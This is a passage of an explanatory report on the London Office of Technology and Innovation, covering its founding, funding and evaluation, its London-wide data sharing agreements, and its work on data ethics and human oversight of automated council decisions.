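# The London Office of Technology and Innovation and its work on data sharing, data ethics and AI in London's boroughs

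## What is LOTI, who set it up and what can it make boroughs do?

The London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) is a membership body that helps London's borough councils work together on technology, data and the redesign of public services. London Councils, the association that represents the boroughs, hosts it. The Greater London Authority (GLA), the city-wide government led by the Mayor, pays part of its costs, and the boroughs that choose to join pay most of the rest. LOTI started work in July 2019 with 15 boroughs and a few staff. It has no legal power over the boroughs. It writes guidance, runs training, organises joint projects and helps councils agree terms for sharing personal data, and in recent years it has also advised them on AI.

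### Why digital work in London was fragmented

London has 33 local authorities: 32 boroughs, each with its own elected council, and the City of London Corporation, which governs the historic financial district. They run many of the services that residents use directly, such as social care and housing. The Greater London Authority (GLA) works across the whole city, and the bodies under the Mayor handle transport, policing, the fire service and a few large development areas (Greater London Authority, 2026). London Councils represents all 33 authorities but does not govern them. Each borough therefore buys its own software, signs its own contracts and keeps its records in its own way, and no higher body is responsible for making the systems match.

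Andrew Collinge (2017), in *The 'Start of the Possible'*, a post on the GLA's data website, described a pilot in which the GLA, the innovation foundation Nesta and six boroughs used machine learning to find houses in multiple occupation (homes shared by several households) that landlords had not declared to the council. It took five months before enough of the boroughs could share and work with matching data. Councils were also duplicating each other's work on the EU's new data protection law, which applied to all of them equally. Collinge argued that nobody should have to deal with questions like these "33 times over".

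### From scoping study to launch

Collinge's post announced a scoping study commissioned jointly by the Greater London Authority (GLA) and London Councils. The consultancies Arup, FutureGov and Stance carried it out in 2017. They took views from more than 20 boroughs, surveyed chief executives and chief information officers in 12 of them, and held four workshops with 60 participants. The Mayor, Sadiq Khan, then publicly proposed LOTI in *Smarter London Together*, his June 2018 roadmap for digital technology in the city. The GLA's *MD2373 London Office of Technology and Innovation*, the Mayor's decision to fund LOTI, makes clear that the roadmap has no statutory force. The Mayor therefore could not use it to make boroughs join.

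*London Office for Technology & Innovation* (2018), a Greater London Authority draft business plan dated 10 October 2018, sets out the detailed case for LOTI. It names five barriers to collaboration. Digital skills and leadership varied widely between councils. Boroughs had no regular way to run joint projects, so they duplicated each other's work. They had little shared evidence about what worked or what others paid. They stored and managed data differently, which made it hard to share data or reuse each other's tools. Universities and technology firms that wanted to work with London's public services faced a confusing number of separate organisations.

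The plan sets four responses against these barriers:

| Option | Extra staff | Yearly cost | Assessment in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | None | None | Collaboration stays piecemeal and depends on personal contacts |
| Enlarge the GLA's own Smart London team | 2 | About £140,000 | Easy to set up, but not independent of the GLA |
| Small independent office | 3, plus a fund for specialists | About £440,000 | Preferred |
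| Larger independent office | 5, plus a larger fund | About £650,000 | Could run more projects at once, but harder to set up and to justify at the outset |

The second option, two more people at City Hall, would have been the cheapest way to get something done, but the boroughs would have seen them as the Mayor's people. The scoping work had also found little or no interest in a framework covering all 33 authorities. That left what the plan called a "coalition of the willing", with a paying inner group called Core LOTI and some benefits for everyone else.

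The GLA and London Councils would each pay £100,000 a year and eight boroughs would each pay £30,000, for a total of £440,000 a year for three years. The itemised costs were a little lower, at about £407,000 in the first year. Roughly £277,000 of that was for three posts and their overheads, and £80,000 was for specialists hired project by project.

The GLA's funding came with two safeguards. LOTI would start only if at least six boroughs signed up. With only six, its income would have been £380,000, less than its itemised costs, and the plan in that case was to shrink the team or look for outside funding. The Mayor's office could also stop paying during 2020-21, because an election was due in May 2020 and one administration could not bind the next.

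In the end 15 boroughs joined, nearly twice the number budgeted for. Computer Weekly dated the launch to 10 June 2019, about two months after the April target. London Councils, in *'New era of digital transformation' boosted as London Office of Technology and Innovation launches*, named Eddie Copeland, then director of government innovation at Nesta, as LOTI's first director. The first projects it listed were digital apprenticeships, an online register of council projects, development of the GLA's public data store, and a framework for sharing information safely between boroughs. LOTI began operating on 15 July, and its annual review counts its anniversaries from that date (LOTI, 2026).

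### Members and money since 2019

The most recent funding decision by the Greater London Authority (GLA), *London Office of Technology and Innovation* (2026), was made on 9 March 2026 and approves up to £100,000 for the financial year 2025-26. By then LOTI had 28 borough members, 13 staff and a core budget of about £1 million a year. The GLA's contribution is the same in cash as in 2019, and London Councils still matches it. The boroughs have funded the budget's growth, so the GLA's share has fallen from about 23% of the planned budget to about 10%. The standard borough fee is now £33,000.

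Twenty-eight full fees and the two grants would total more than £1.1 million, but some boroughs pay a reduced fee. The Greater London Authority's *LOTI's income and expenditure 2022-23 to 2024-25* shows that six of the 24 members at that time paid £22,500 because they shared an IT service with a neighbour.

LOTI had 15 member boroughs in July 2019 and 27 in October 2023, according to the Greater London Authority's *Evaluation of the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI)* (2024). It had 28 by March 2024, and the GLA still gave that figure in March 2026. In August 2026, LOTI's "about" page gave 27. A borough may have left over the summer, but the page also gave a team of ten while naming 13 people, which suggests that the text was out of date.

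Core income excludes grants for particular projects, which can be large. By July 2023 LOTI had secured £3 million in outside funding, much of it for Get Online London, a service that gives people devices, mobile data and help with getting online. LOTI's own spending came to £2.5 million over its first four financial years. About 70% of that paid for staff and hosting, which fits its main work of getting other organisations to talk to each other.

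### What LOTI can do without powers

The business plan rules out compulsion. LOTI would not try to control what boroughs spend or decide on technology, or do "anything that directly causes expenditure by a borough". When they join, members agree to pay a fee, sign the Local Digital Declaration (a set of national commitments on council technology), name someone to lead their work with LOTI, and lend staff time to joint projects. But a borough that does little after signing loses only the benefit of its fee.

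Boroughs have more power over LOTI than it has over them. In a question-and-answer page that LOTI published in March 2024, Copeland wrote that it formally answers to London Councils' executive committee and reports to two borough chief executives. He called members' annual decision on whether to renew a "much more real" check, and wrote that if boroughs decide collaborating is more trouble than it is worth, LOTI is finished. The GLA also has some control over LOTI, because the two agree deliverables in return for the GLA's grant, but neither the grant nor membership gives LOTI power over a borough.

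This affects how LOTI chooses projects. At first it let members suggest projects and vote on them, which Copeland said produced a "hodge-podge". Now the staff listen for problems that several councils share, propose projects, and decide which to pursue at a monthly meeting with the boroughs' digital leaders. A project needs at least three interested boroughs, and LOTI hopes others will copy what works. It rarely asks every borough to do the same thing. The main exception is the rules for sharing data, which are of little use unless everyone follows them.

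LOTI has staff time, some seed money, a recognised name and a network of people with the same problems, but no authority over boroughs. The GLA's evaluators collected examples of boroughs working together through it. One borough faced a large new bill for Java software and asked about it in LOTI's WhatsApp group. Its digital leader thought a tip from another council had saved a few hundred thousand pounds. Another leader found that suppliers responded better to a request from ten boroughs than from one. Hackney, which suffered a severe cyber-attack during the pandemic, told the others what had gone wrong and what it would do differently.

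The same evaluation also describes a clear failure. LOTI's members tried to compile a shared list of the software each council used and when each contract came up for renewal. Such a list would let boroughs with expiring contracts negotiate together. One interviewee called it "a very simple thing" that every council should already have. Only one or two boroughs produced theirs. Nobody had objected to the idea, but the information was scattered across departments, collecting it was nobody's priority, and LOTI could not make boroughs do it.

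### The 2024 evaluation

LOTI commissioned the evaluation from City Intelligence, the GLA's research unit, which published it in January 2024. The researchers surveyed digital and data staff in member boroughs in July 2023 and heard back from 31 people in 18 boroughs. They also interviewed six senior digital leaders from boroughs and two people from LOTI, and looked at the value for money of seven activities.

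Among members who responded, 96% were satisfied with LOTI's performance, 71% of them "very" satisfied, and none were dissatisfied. All felt supported by LOTI's staff. Use of particular projects varied much more. While 82% had used something from Get Online London, 86% had used nothing from a map of electric vehicle charging points. A few interviewees called LOTI "nice to have", which is a concern because it depends on voluntary subscriptions from councils that are short of money.

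The biggest obstacle to taking part was lack of time and capacity, which 75% of respondents named. The true figure across London may well be higher, since staff with no time are also the least likely to fill in a survey, and seven member boroughs did not reply. Some interviewees said that boroughs with spare capacity volunteer first, that the same ones tend to lead, and that LOTI may end up building its programme around what it hears from them. The 2018 business plan listed similar risks, including that LOTI might come to look like an exclusive club or widen the gap between the strongest digital councils and the weakest. Its main remedy was to make LOTI's outputs available to every borough, but this helps less when boroughs lack people with time to use them. One interviewee doubted that anyone had read a procurement toolkit that LOTI had paid for.

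The favourable results are decent evidence that the people who deal with LOTI value it, and so are the membership figures, since councils under heavy financial pressure kept paying. But LOTI commissioned the study, and the GLA, which carried it out, is both a funder and a member. The researchers chose interviewees who had been involved from the start, which favours people who had found reasons to stay. With 31 respondents, one person's answer changes a result by about three percentage points. The evaluators did not interview technology firms, central government or other outside partners.

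The larger gap is that the study did not measure whether any Londoner got better care, housing or advice because of LOTI. It is explicitly not a full impact evaluation, and its financial estimates cover savings to public bodies, such as at least £300,000 on recruitment support and a possible £1.4 million from data sharing agreements. Measuring the effects on residents would have been difficult because LOTI had not been recording such outcomes in the activities under review. Under the 2018 plan, LOTI was to have a monitoring plan from the outset, with a named owner for each benefit. Five years later, the evaluators knew of only one LOTI project with a worked-out account of how its activities should lead to results.

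The GLA relied on this evaluation when it renewed its grant to LOTI in March 2026, but it stated one finding with more certainty. The evaluation found that data sharing agreements had "potentially" saved £1.4 million, while the GLA wrote that LOTI "had delivered" those savings. Most of the other achievements the GLA listed were things LOTI had produced or hosted, such as 70 guides and 100 events a year.

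### Funding and plans for 2026-27

The March 2026 decision commits money only for 2025-26, and the GLA signed it with three weeks of that year left. It leaves the grants for 2026-27 and 2027-28 to be confirmed once the Mayor's budget has passed, although the 2026-27 budget had passed eleven days before the GLA signed. The next payment is provisionally scheduled for March 2027, after LOTI has submitted a report on the year. If that pattern holds, LOTI will again go through most of a financial year before receiving the GLA's share of that year's funding.

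LOTI could keep running if £100,000 arrived late or not at all. The Greater London Authority's *LOTI's income and expenditure 2025-26 to 2027-28* shows a total budget of £2.48 million for 2026-27 against planned spending of £1.63 million. The totals appear to include unspent money from earlier years, as LOTI's previous accounts did. If so, LOTI will receive about £1.2 million in new income in 2026-27 and plans to spend some £400,000 more than that, using the unspent money to cover the difference. Losing several boroughs would be more serious, and the GLA rates both the likelihood and the impact of boroughs leaving as medium.

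The GLA also expects a further full evaluation of LOTI during 2026-27, scheduled for December 2026, and another a year later. For future evaluations, the first study recommended deciding what to measure before a project begins and finding a comparison group for experimental projects.

Those recommendations will matter more if LOTI's largest plan goes ahead. In July 2026 Copeland announced that LOTI plans to set up a Centre for New Public Services, where boroughs would work with charities, companies and other public bodies to replace services, such as social care and temporary accommodation, that they can no longer afford to run in their present form. The argument is that improving the current models will not be enough to meet demand, and that few councils have the time, money or tolerance for risk to build a new version of a service while still running the old one. LOTI has tried the method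 on a small scale. According to The MJ, a local government magazine, LOTI used immersive theatre to take directors of adult social care through residents' experience of the system, and participants then tested ideas such as large-scale volunteering on mock-ups rather than live services.

Copeland gave no budget or opening date for the Centre. It would take LOTI far from its original remit, which he once described as "fixing the plumbing". The 2024 evaluation had already raised the question of whether LOTI could take on London's biggest problems and still give its growing membership the everyday help it was paying for.

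## How did LOTI change the way boroughs share personal data?

Councils, the police and the health service share personal data every day, for example to protect children or to manage the risk from violent offenders. They usually record the purpose, the conditions and each party's responsibilities in a data sharing agreement. Before LOTI, a citywide organisation such as the Metropolitan Police could have to go through 33 separate drafting and approval processes for what was in substance one agreement.

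LOTI's *How did the Pan-London DSA project come to be?* reports that under the old system, some agreements took years to approve and were due for review by then. Organisations held up drafts because they preferred a different structure or branding. The Greater London Authority's evaluation adds that some staff arranged to share data without involving their colleagues in information governance (the rules, roles and paperwork that keep an organisation's use of data lawful and secure), and so did not know the risks. Others had little experience of sharing data and were too cautious.

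LOTI's estimate of how long data sharing used to take has grown over time. In October 2020 Copeland wrote in LOTI's *Let's finally fix data sharing in London* that arranging to share data between several boroughs could take six months or more. LOTI's *Data Foundations* said the information governance alone took six months to a year. By July 2026 LOTI was saying that this stage used to take 2 to 10 years and now took "just weeks". The evaluators had only anecdotes from LOTI's staff, and thought it unlikely that anyone had documented the delays more formally. Since LOTI has given dates and durations for some of the newer agreements, it is fairly safe to say that the process became much faster, but not to say how many times faster.

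### The six measures of 2020

LOTI began with two workshops, led by Camden, for borough information governance officers in autumn 2019. During the pandemic, boroughs urgently needed to find vulnerable children who received free school meals but went to school outside their home borough. They finished the information governance work in two days but then shared no data, which Copeland blamed on the lack of a common way to send it.

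In October 2020 LOTI urged every borough to adopt six measures by the end of the year. The GLA and London's chief digital officer, Theo Blackwell, endorsed them. So did Information Governance for London (IGfL), the group of borough information governance officers. LOTI's *Six measures for borough data and IG teams* (2020) asked boroughs to:

1. Design each data project around a result, by asking "Who could do what differently if they had better information?"
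2. Send shared data through the London Datastore, the GLA's data platform.
3. Let IGfL draft or vet any agreement that involves several boroughs.
4. Follow a seven-step information governance process written by LOTI and IGfL.
5. Write agreements on the Information Sharing Gateway, a website where all the parties work on a single copy.
6. Use a piece of software called Dapian for data protection impact assessments, which are written assessments of the risks that a use of personal data poses to people. The law requires one when the risk is high.

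The first measure has a legal purpose as well as a practical one. Councils often wanted to collect all the data on a problem and see what they could learn from it, but they cannot complete the governance process for personal data without stating exactly what they will use it for.

The argument for the second measure is that it needs fewer links. If each of 33 authorities shares data directly with the other 32, London needs 33 × 32 / 2 = 528 links, counting each pair once. If each authority connects to a central hub instead, it needs 33. Adding another organisation would take 33 new links without the hub and one with it. The hub also makes it easier to keep everyone on the same version of a dataset, but it does not give anyone permission to share. London Datastore's *Local data sharing* points out that an agreement between a few partners can be hard to extend as a service grows, because the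 legal basis for sharing sometimes covers only the original partners.

The seven-step process sets out what needs to happen at each stage of a data project, who should take part and which tools they should use. Its main aim is to involve information governance officers early, because they had often joined after a project was designed, found a serious problem and delayed the launch. LOTI's *Information Governance Workshop* (2019) describes an earlier process with five stages: an idea, a concept review, a statement of intent, an impact assessment and a sharing agreement. The boroughs' officers had already recommended joining at the concept review, when it is still easy to change what data a project collects. Of the steps in the final version, LOTI and IGfL went on to reorganise four and five the most.

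### How one group drafts for the whole city

The first test was an agreement between the boroughs and the Metropolitan Police on safeguarding children. Representatives of five boroughs and the police drafted it in three months. LOTI's *Pan-London Data Sharing Agreements Project* says this took place between November 2020 and January 2021, while the evaluation says January to March 2021.

LOTI's *The Pan-London DSA working group approach* explains the resulting method. Each project has a lead, usually from a borough, the police, London Councils or the GLA, who knows the work and has contacts in all the organisations. LOTI and the boroughs' governance officers help the lead form a working group, typically of about five governance officers and five practitioners, such as housing or social care staff. The group assesses the risks to the people whose data the parties will share. It writes the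 agreement over several meetings, consulting specialist bodies where necessary, and then recommends it to the other organisations. LOTI helps publish the agreement on the Information Sharing Gateway, where each of them decides whether to sign.

Organisations outside the group may propose changes only if they find material factual errors. Other requests wait until the next review. A borough can add a "top-up" to the shared impact assessment to cover local risks, and it keeps its local procedures in separate documents, but it cannot alter the agreement. This restriction accounts for most of the time saved, but a borough outside the group has to trust the judgement of a few colleagues elsewhere while remaining legally responsible for what it does with the data.

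The method can work quickly. In *How good information governance allows big things to happen in London*, Tom Rintoul of Social Finance, which had worked with LOTI on several projects, described an agreement that took 45 days from concept to signing, including 20 days of scrutiny. It involved 30 boroughs and some difficult issues.

But the groups relied on volunteers, who were sometimes hard to find, and some drafts stalled because nobody was chasing progress or settling disagreements. In January 2022 LOTI and its partners tried a part-time coordinator for three months. LOTI's timeline lists seven more agreements completed that March, on subjects including adult safeguarding and Prevent, the government's counter-radicalisation programme. The trial led to a permanent post, and Victoria Blyth started as London's first Pan-London Information Governance Lead in October 2022. LOTI's *A week in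 the life* (2023) describes her first three months. The lead runs the drafting and review of London-wide agreements and advises on projects at an early stage.

The Metropolitan Police, London Councils and the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC), which oversees the police, each pay a third of the cost of the information governance lead. MOPAC's *Pan-London Information Governance Lead* (2024) puts the total at £115,210 for 2024-25 and £123,982 for 2025-26. It gives £113,630 for 2026-27, but MOPAC's own share for that year implies about £133,630, so the lower figure is probably a typing error. Policing bodies therefore pay two-thirds of the cost of a lead whom MOPAC describes as a "trusted mediator" between the police and the boroughs. Her main funders have an interest in seeing agreements signed, though this does not show that she favours the police.

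### Where the £1.4 million comes from

The Greater London Authority's evaluators estimated what the new method saved between April 2021 and March 2023. Nobody had recorded the staff time involved, so they compared two sets of assumptions:

| | Working groups | Separate agreements |
|---|---|---|
| London-wide agreements, or their equivalent | 20 | 13 |
| Staff time for each | 61.25 days | 578 days |
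| Total staff cost | £317,175 | £1,945,512 |
| Information governance lead, two years | £189,432 | None |
| Gateway licence, two years | £14,820 | None |
| Total cost | £521,427 | £1,945,512 |

The difference is £1,424,085. The 578 days come from assuming that each of the 33 authorities, plus the police or another agency, would spend 9.5 days of a governance officer's time and 7.5 days of a practitioner's (34 × 17 = 578). The evaluators priced each day at about £259.

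The evaluation's figure for working groups is too low. The staff times it lists add up to 74.75 days per agreement, not 61.25, and they leave out two working-group members from the police or another agency. Including them brings the total to 87.25 days and adds about £135,000 to the cost of the 20 agreements. But the evaluators also counted two full years of the lead's salary for a period in which she worked only six months. This overstates the cost by about £142,000, so the two errors roughly cancel out.

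The assumption of 13 agreements matters much more. The evaluators accepted that boroughs would never have completed all 20 projects the old way, and assumed they would have prioritised 13. If the true number were eight, the saving would fall to about £680,000. The new method would still have paid for itself with as few as four. The estimate also depends on whether each borough would have started from scratch, since copying a neighbour's agreement would have taken less time.

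The lead herself estimated the staff time saved, and an experienced borough officer checked her estimates. The saving is staff time that councils could use for other work, rather than money they could cut from their budgets. The working groups very probably saved a lot of effort, but the evaluators were right to call the £1.4 million only a potential saving.

### Why Dapian spread less well

Dapian guides non-specialist staff through an impact assessment in plain English and flags likely risks. LOTI developed it with eight other organisations, including Leeds City Council and the Greater Manchester Combined Authority. LOTI spent £20,000 on development and another £66,000 on first-year licences for eight boroughs, having offered to pay for at least ten.

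One borough that helped develop the software estimated that it cut a typical assessment from nine days to three, saving about £1,475 in staff time. At that rate, each of the eight boroughs had to complete at least eight assessments in the first year to cover the project's costs. After that, a borough paying the £8,000 annual licence would need about six a year to break even. Nobody recorded how many assessments boroughs completed with Dapian, and the evaluators could not find out how many boroughs kept paying.

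They concluded that boroughs had different requirements and different amounts of time and money to put into a shared product. Boroughs also had less incentive to buy Dapian than to sign the London-wide agreements. Signing an agreement is free and gives a borough access to a common arrangement, while Dapian offers a borough much the same benefit whether or not its neighbours buy it. The working groups may also have reduced the need for Dapian, because they write one impact assessment for everyone. LOTI's *Information Governance Hub* now offers templates, a guide to impact assessments and checklists for buying AI, but does not list Dapian.

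### The Gangs Violence Matrix

One of the first London-wide agreements covered the Gangs Violence Matrix, the Metropolitan Police's database of alleged gang members. The regulator had already found serious faults with the database, so this case is a good test of whether reaching agreements faster also makes the sharing fair.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, investigated the Matrix in 2018. The ICO's *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix* accepts that tackling violent gang crime was a valid purpose, but the regulator found that the police were using the database unlawfully. They did not properly distinguish victims of crime from offenders and shared the data more widely than necessary. ITPro's *ICO says Metropolitan Police breached data protection laws with Gangs Matrix* reported that 78% of the people listed were black, and that the police had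 not assessed the data protection risks since the database began in 2012. They also kept informal lists of people who no longer met the criteria. Local Government Lawyer's *ICO says Metropolitan Police have complied with Gangs Matrix enforcement notice* adds that the police had no equality impact assessment for the Matrix, and that it had lacked effective central oversight for several years.

In November 2018 the ICO ordered the police to make changes, including clearly separating victims from offenders. The police accepted the order, but Local Government Lawyer quoted a senior officer saying they would continue to use the Matrix. The ICO eventually accepted that the police had complied, after they removed 374 people from the Matrix.

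The London-wide agreement followed in May 2021. Specialists from the police, Camden, Hammersmith and Fulham, and Lewisham wrote it, and Barnet Council's *Data Sharing Agreement* is a published copy. The agreement requires each organisation to vet and train its staff and to control who can see the data. Staff must consider whether sharing is necessary and proportionate, and record each decision to share or withhold data, along with the lawful basis and the recipient. The police must check information before they pass it on. The parties must review the agreement after six months and then every year.

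If staff followed them, these rules would have dealt with much of the regulator's concern about excessive sharing and poor oversight, but they could do much less about who was on the list. The agreement allowed councils to use the Matrix both to offer people housing, education and jobs and to take enforcement action against them. If the police had wrongly recorded a victim as a gang member, a council officer could follow every step in the agreement and still act on the mistake. The victim could not normally prevent this by refusing consent, because public bodies generally relied on other legal grounds. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner at the time of the investigation, had warned about the effect on people's chances of getting housing or a job.

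A single agreement can also spread a bad arrangement across the city faster than 33 separate ones. It is easier for outsiders to examine, since they can read one document instead of 33, and its terms encouraged all parties to publish it. But a working group set up to agree the terms for sharing a database is poorly placed to decide whether the database should exist. The police later discontinued the Matrix while reviewing how they identify people involved in violent crime or at risk of it.

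### Joining up homelessness data

The Strategic Insights Tool, a data platform on rough sleeping, is LOTI's largest example of what shared agreements make possible. People who sleep rough often deal with outreach workers, hostels and several councils, which all keep separate records. By 2023 LOTI had secured £340,000 from central government and the boroughs to build a platform connecting these records. LOTI's *Rough Sleeping Insights Project* describes a pilot with Camden, Hillingdon, Lambeth, Westminster and their hostel providers between June and September 2023. LOTI had extended the tool to all the boroughs by February 2024.

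*Using AI to better understand and support homelessness interventions in London*, by Humpleby and MacTavish, describes how the tool combines data from 45 organisations. The data consist of outreach workers' records of people seen sleeping on the streets, hostel providers' case records, and councils' records of homelessness applications. The tool converts the records to a common format, finds those that belong to the same person, and joins them into a single "journey" through the system. Users see charts of journeys for groups of people, not individual files.

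Matching records is the difficult part, because names contain typing errors and some people give false ones. The tool uses unsupervised machine learning, meaning the model finds patterns without being trained on examples that people have labelled as right or wrong. It compares details such as names, dates of birth, telephone numbers and National Insurance numbers, and links two records only if it estimates at least an 85% probability that they belong to the same person.

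The high threshold is meant to avoid merging two different people, but it makes the tool miss some genuine matches. It finds about 91 in every 100. When it misses one, the same person can appear as two, and someone returning to the streets can look like a newcomer. This could make repeat homelessness look rarer than it is, which matters because one of the tool's purposes is to measure whether rough sleeping is becoming "non-recurrent". Humpleby and MacTavish do not give a rate for false matches, and the 85% threshold cannot replace one because it is the model's own estimate of its confidence.

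They considered the missing matches acceptable because the tool is for spotting trends, not for managing individual cases. That is reasonable because a wrong match might distort a chart, but it should not affect anyone's housing application. The same error rate would be much harder to defend if councils started using the matches to make decisions about individuals.

The tool also depended on small charities that had little expertise in data protection. Blyth's team gave them guidance, and one of them, the Single Homeless Project, said this gave it the confidence to change its policy and privacy notice and join the pilot. Before the wider launch, Social Finance reviewed the information governance, and LOTI published the impact assessment and the agreement.

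In September 2026, Blackwell explained the work to Andrews (2026) in *How London is using data matching to tackle homelessness*. LOTI has also led the data work in a £3.5 million London programme to prevent rough sleeping. LOTI lists "key outcomes" for the tool, such as learning which strategies work, but these are still aims. Joining the records was a considerable achievement, but it does not show that fewer people are sleeping on the streets.

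A smaller project produced a more direct result on free school meals, an area where data sharing had failed in 2020. In the year to June 2026, LOTI completed a pilot in which four boroughs used data to enrol about 300 pupils automatically, and it is now extending the scheme across London.

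## What does LOTI ask of councils on data ethics and human oversight?

A data sharing agreement can be lawful and still allow a use of data that residents would think unfair. LOTI treats this as a matter of data ethics, meaning standards for collecting, sharing and using data that go beyond a council's legal obligations. It bases those standards on what residents expect of local government.

Councils want to link more kinds of data and act on them sooner, sometimes before a resident asks for help. When LOTI extended its ethics work to all members in October 2022, it cited surveys showing that residents lacked confidence in such technology. LOTI thought their doubts were often justified, because councils had no consistent way of checking that their practice met residents' standards.

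### From Camden's charter to 16 recommendations

LOTI's *Data Ethics* traces the work to a workshop in February 2020, where boroughs reviewed existing ethics tools and discussed which to try. With LOTI's support, Camden then held in-depth discussions with residents about the council's use of data, and used the results in its Data Charter, a set of commitments to residents. The Greater London Authority's evaluation lists £10,000 that LOTI spent on consultants for a data ethics charter, most likely Camden's. According to LOTI, a residents' panel met over three weekends about a year after Camden adopted the charter to check it and suggest improvements. The panel gave residents a way to hold the council to the charter, which LOTI calls "directly accountable to residents".

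Brent instead set up a data ethics board, where people from inside and outside the council comment on data projects. Computer Weekly's *LOTI to develop data ethics governance approach for London* (2021) reported that LOTI was studying Brent's methods alongside those of Transport for London and the Essex Centre for Data Analytics. This research led to 15 draft recommendations and then, in October 2022, to a final set of 16. Many were new to local government, so LOTI's *Putting Data Ethics into Practice* suggested that councils try one from each of four groups and see what worked.

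| Group | What LOTI recommends |
|---|---|
| Principles and values | Adopt ethical principles; write them into a policy or data strategy |
| Resident engagement | Publish how the council uses data; tell residents when complex systems affect them; consult residents before setting policy on new or divisive uses; improve residents' understanding of data |
| Governance and processes | Map out when a project team should consider ethics; test ethics tools; share assessments; set up an ethics board; give residents a simple way to appeal; hold suppliers to the same standards |
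| Skills and culture | Train staff and leaders; keep discussing ethics across the organisation; include ethics in job descriptions; hire a data ethicist |

LOTI now calls this set of recommendations its Data and AI Ethics Capabilities Framework and last updated it in December 2024. The original version asked councils to adopt five universal principles, while LOTI's *Data & AI Ethics Capabilities Framework* (2024) asks each council to choose principles that reflect its own values and those of its residents. That page has entries for only 15 of the 16 recommendations. It has no entry for consulting residents before setting policy on new or divisive uses, which is the recommendation closest to what Camden did. The omission may be a mistake, because LOTI's *Data & AI Ethics Capabilities Framework* still includes the recommendation in an overview of all 16.

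A project team following the framework would start with a set of questions such as the Data Ethics Canvas, a worksheet from the Open Data Institute. At the design stage, it would also decide whether residents need a way to appeal. It would then publish its assessment so other boroughs could see how it had dealt with the risks. This ethics assessment is separate from the data protection impact assessment.

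An ethics board can advise on individual projects and on policy, but few councils have one. In *Calls for AI ethics and data ethics boards*, Peters cited research by the Local Government Association, the national body for councils. The research found that one in ten councils had a data ethics board and 14% had an AI ethics board.

The framework includes hiring a data ethicist, but LOTI recommends that councils train all their data staff first. Hiring an ethicist first risks leaving ethics to one person when everyone who uses or manages data should think about it. There are also too few qualified candidates for every council to hire one. If a council later appoints an ethicist with the power to stop projects, that person should not report to the managers developing those projects.

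The Local Government Association's *Ethical data stewardship at Gloucestershire County Council* warns that progress can slow when ethics is a small part of several people's jobs, and recommends a named lead with protected time. LOTI's members could easily run into the same problem, since lack of time is the reason they most often give for not taking part in its work.

### The London Data Ethics Service

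LOTI responded to the shortage of ethicists by having the boroughs share one. It launched the London Data Ethics Service on 12 October 2022 and appointed Sam Nutt, one of its researchers, as London's first data ethicist, a part-time role. In *London's first Data Ethicist appointed*, Wray (2022) quoted Nutt as saying that councils might need their own ethicists once they used data in far more complex ways.

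LOTI's *London Data Ethics Service* (2022) describes three kinds of help. For individual projects, LOTI offers half-day workshops, followed by specific recommendations. It also helps councils put the 16 recommendations into practice, and it works with outside organisations on policy and research for all of London.

LOTI's *Getting better at data ethics with ODI* suggests what such a workshop might cover. Before the launch, Nutt and his colleague Jay Saggar took the Open Data Institute's ethics course, and Saggar used LOTI's plans for joining up rough sleeping data as a case study. He concluded that even with strong legal and technical protections, including replacing names with codes, the team needed to assess how poor or missing data might affect people. Leaving out immigration status could help to build trust. The course also showed that LOTI's recommendations offered nothing specific to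 the analysts who build models, who are well placed to spot bias.

That was a training exercise, not a review by the service. On its page about the service, LOTI promises to share lessons from the work, but it does not name a project the service has reviewed or describe anything a borough changed as a result. This makes it hard to tell whether a half-day workshop makes much difference.

It is also unclear whether the service still operates. In late November 2026, LOTI's *Our Team* page listed no data ethicist, though the duties it gave for Victoria Blyth, the information governance lead, included helping LOTI with data ethics procedures. The service's page still named Nutt as the contact in June 2026, but his latest article on LOTI's website dates from March 2025. LOTI does not appear to have announced the end of the post or the service. Most likely, Nutt has left and LOTI has not replaced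 him.

### Doubts about the "human in the loop"

LOTI's *Humans in the Loop*, Nutt's last article, launched a research project on the officers who check the output of AI and other automated systems. Councils were increasingly giving officers this role in the hope that they would catch the software's mistakes and that, with an officer involved, the system would not legally count as fully automated.

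Nutt doubted that councils could count on either. An officer may lack the time, skills or information to question a recommendation, and financial pressure may encourage them to approve it quickly. People can also add their own biases. Officers are hard to hold to account if nobody has defined their role, and it may be unfair to blame frontline staff for a system they did not choose. Nutt feared that councils would adopt riskier systems because they believed an officer had removed the risk, a problem the researcher Ben Green had called "a false sense of security".

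Nutt still saw reasons to keep people involved. A person can answer for a mistake in a way that software cannot, officers learn about their area by talking to residents, and residents may prefer a human decision even if it is worse. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 91% of UK adults were concerned about computers making important decisions without human input.

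Nutt wrote that "we simply don't know" how effective human oversight is. The ICO cites figures showing that 84% of organisations using AI say they check its output, and 67% report significant checking. These figures are self-reported and do not measure how many mistakes the checks find. A council could measure this by giving reviewers some cases that it knows the software got wrong.

LOTI promised a final report with practical recommendations. In August 2026, its *Responsible AI*, which lists LOTI's work in this area, included a legal report LOTI had produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, but not the final report.

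### When the law treats a decision as solely automated

Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) sets out the law as it stood on 1 January 2026. LOTI had asked the firm about four situations that people might describe as human oversight. The special rules on automated decisions do not directly cover an officer helping to train a model or a board choosing which tools to buy. They may cover an officer correcting a system's outputs if the officer is dealing with decisions about individuals. When a resident reports a mistake, the council has to work out whether the resident is using a legal right to a review or an objection.

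Those rules apply when software makes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement. A decision is significant if it affects someone's legal rights or has a similarly serious effect on them. The ICO's new draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives the examples of refusing someone a benefit and calculating how much tax they owe. For the rules to apply, the software must also evaluate something about the person. If it only applies a fixed rule, the ICO regards whoever set the rule as having made the decision.

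For human involvement to be meaningful, the draft says the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand how the system works and where it can go wrong;
- consider the data and other factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every decision, because occasional spot checks leave the rest unreviewed. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as review. The review must take place before the council applies the decision, and the council should record what the reviewer did.

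The ICO had raised the concern about token reviews by 2019. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarised the regulator's warning that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the software and could not show they had properly assessed its output. The ICO also wanted reviewers to feel confident that their employer would not penalise them for overruling the software.

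### What changed in February 2026

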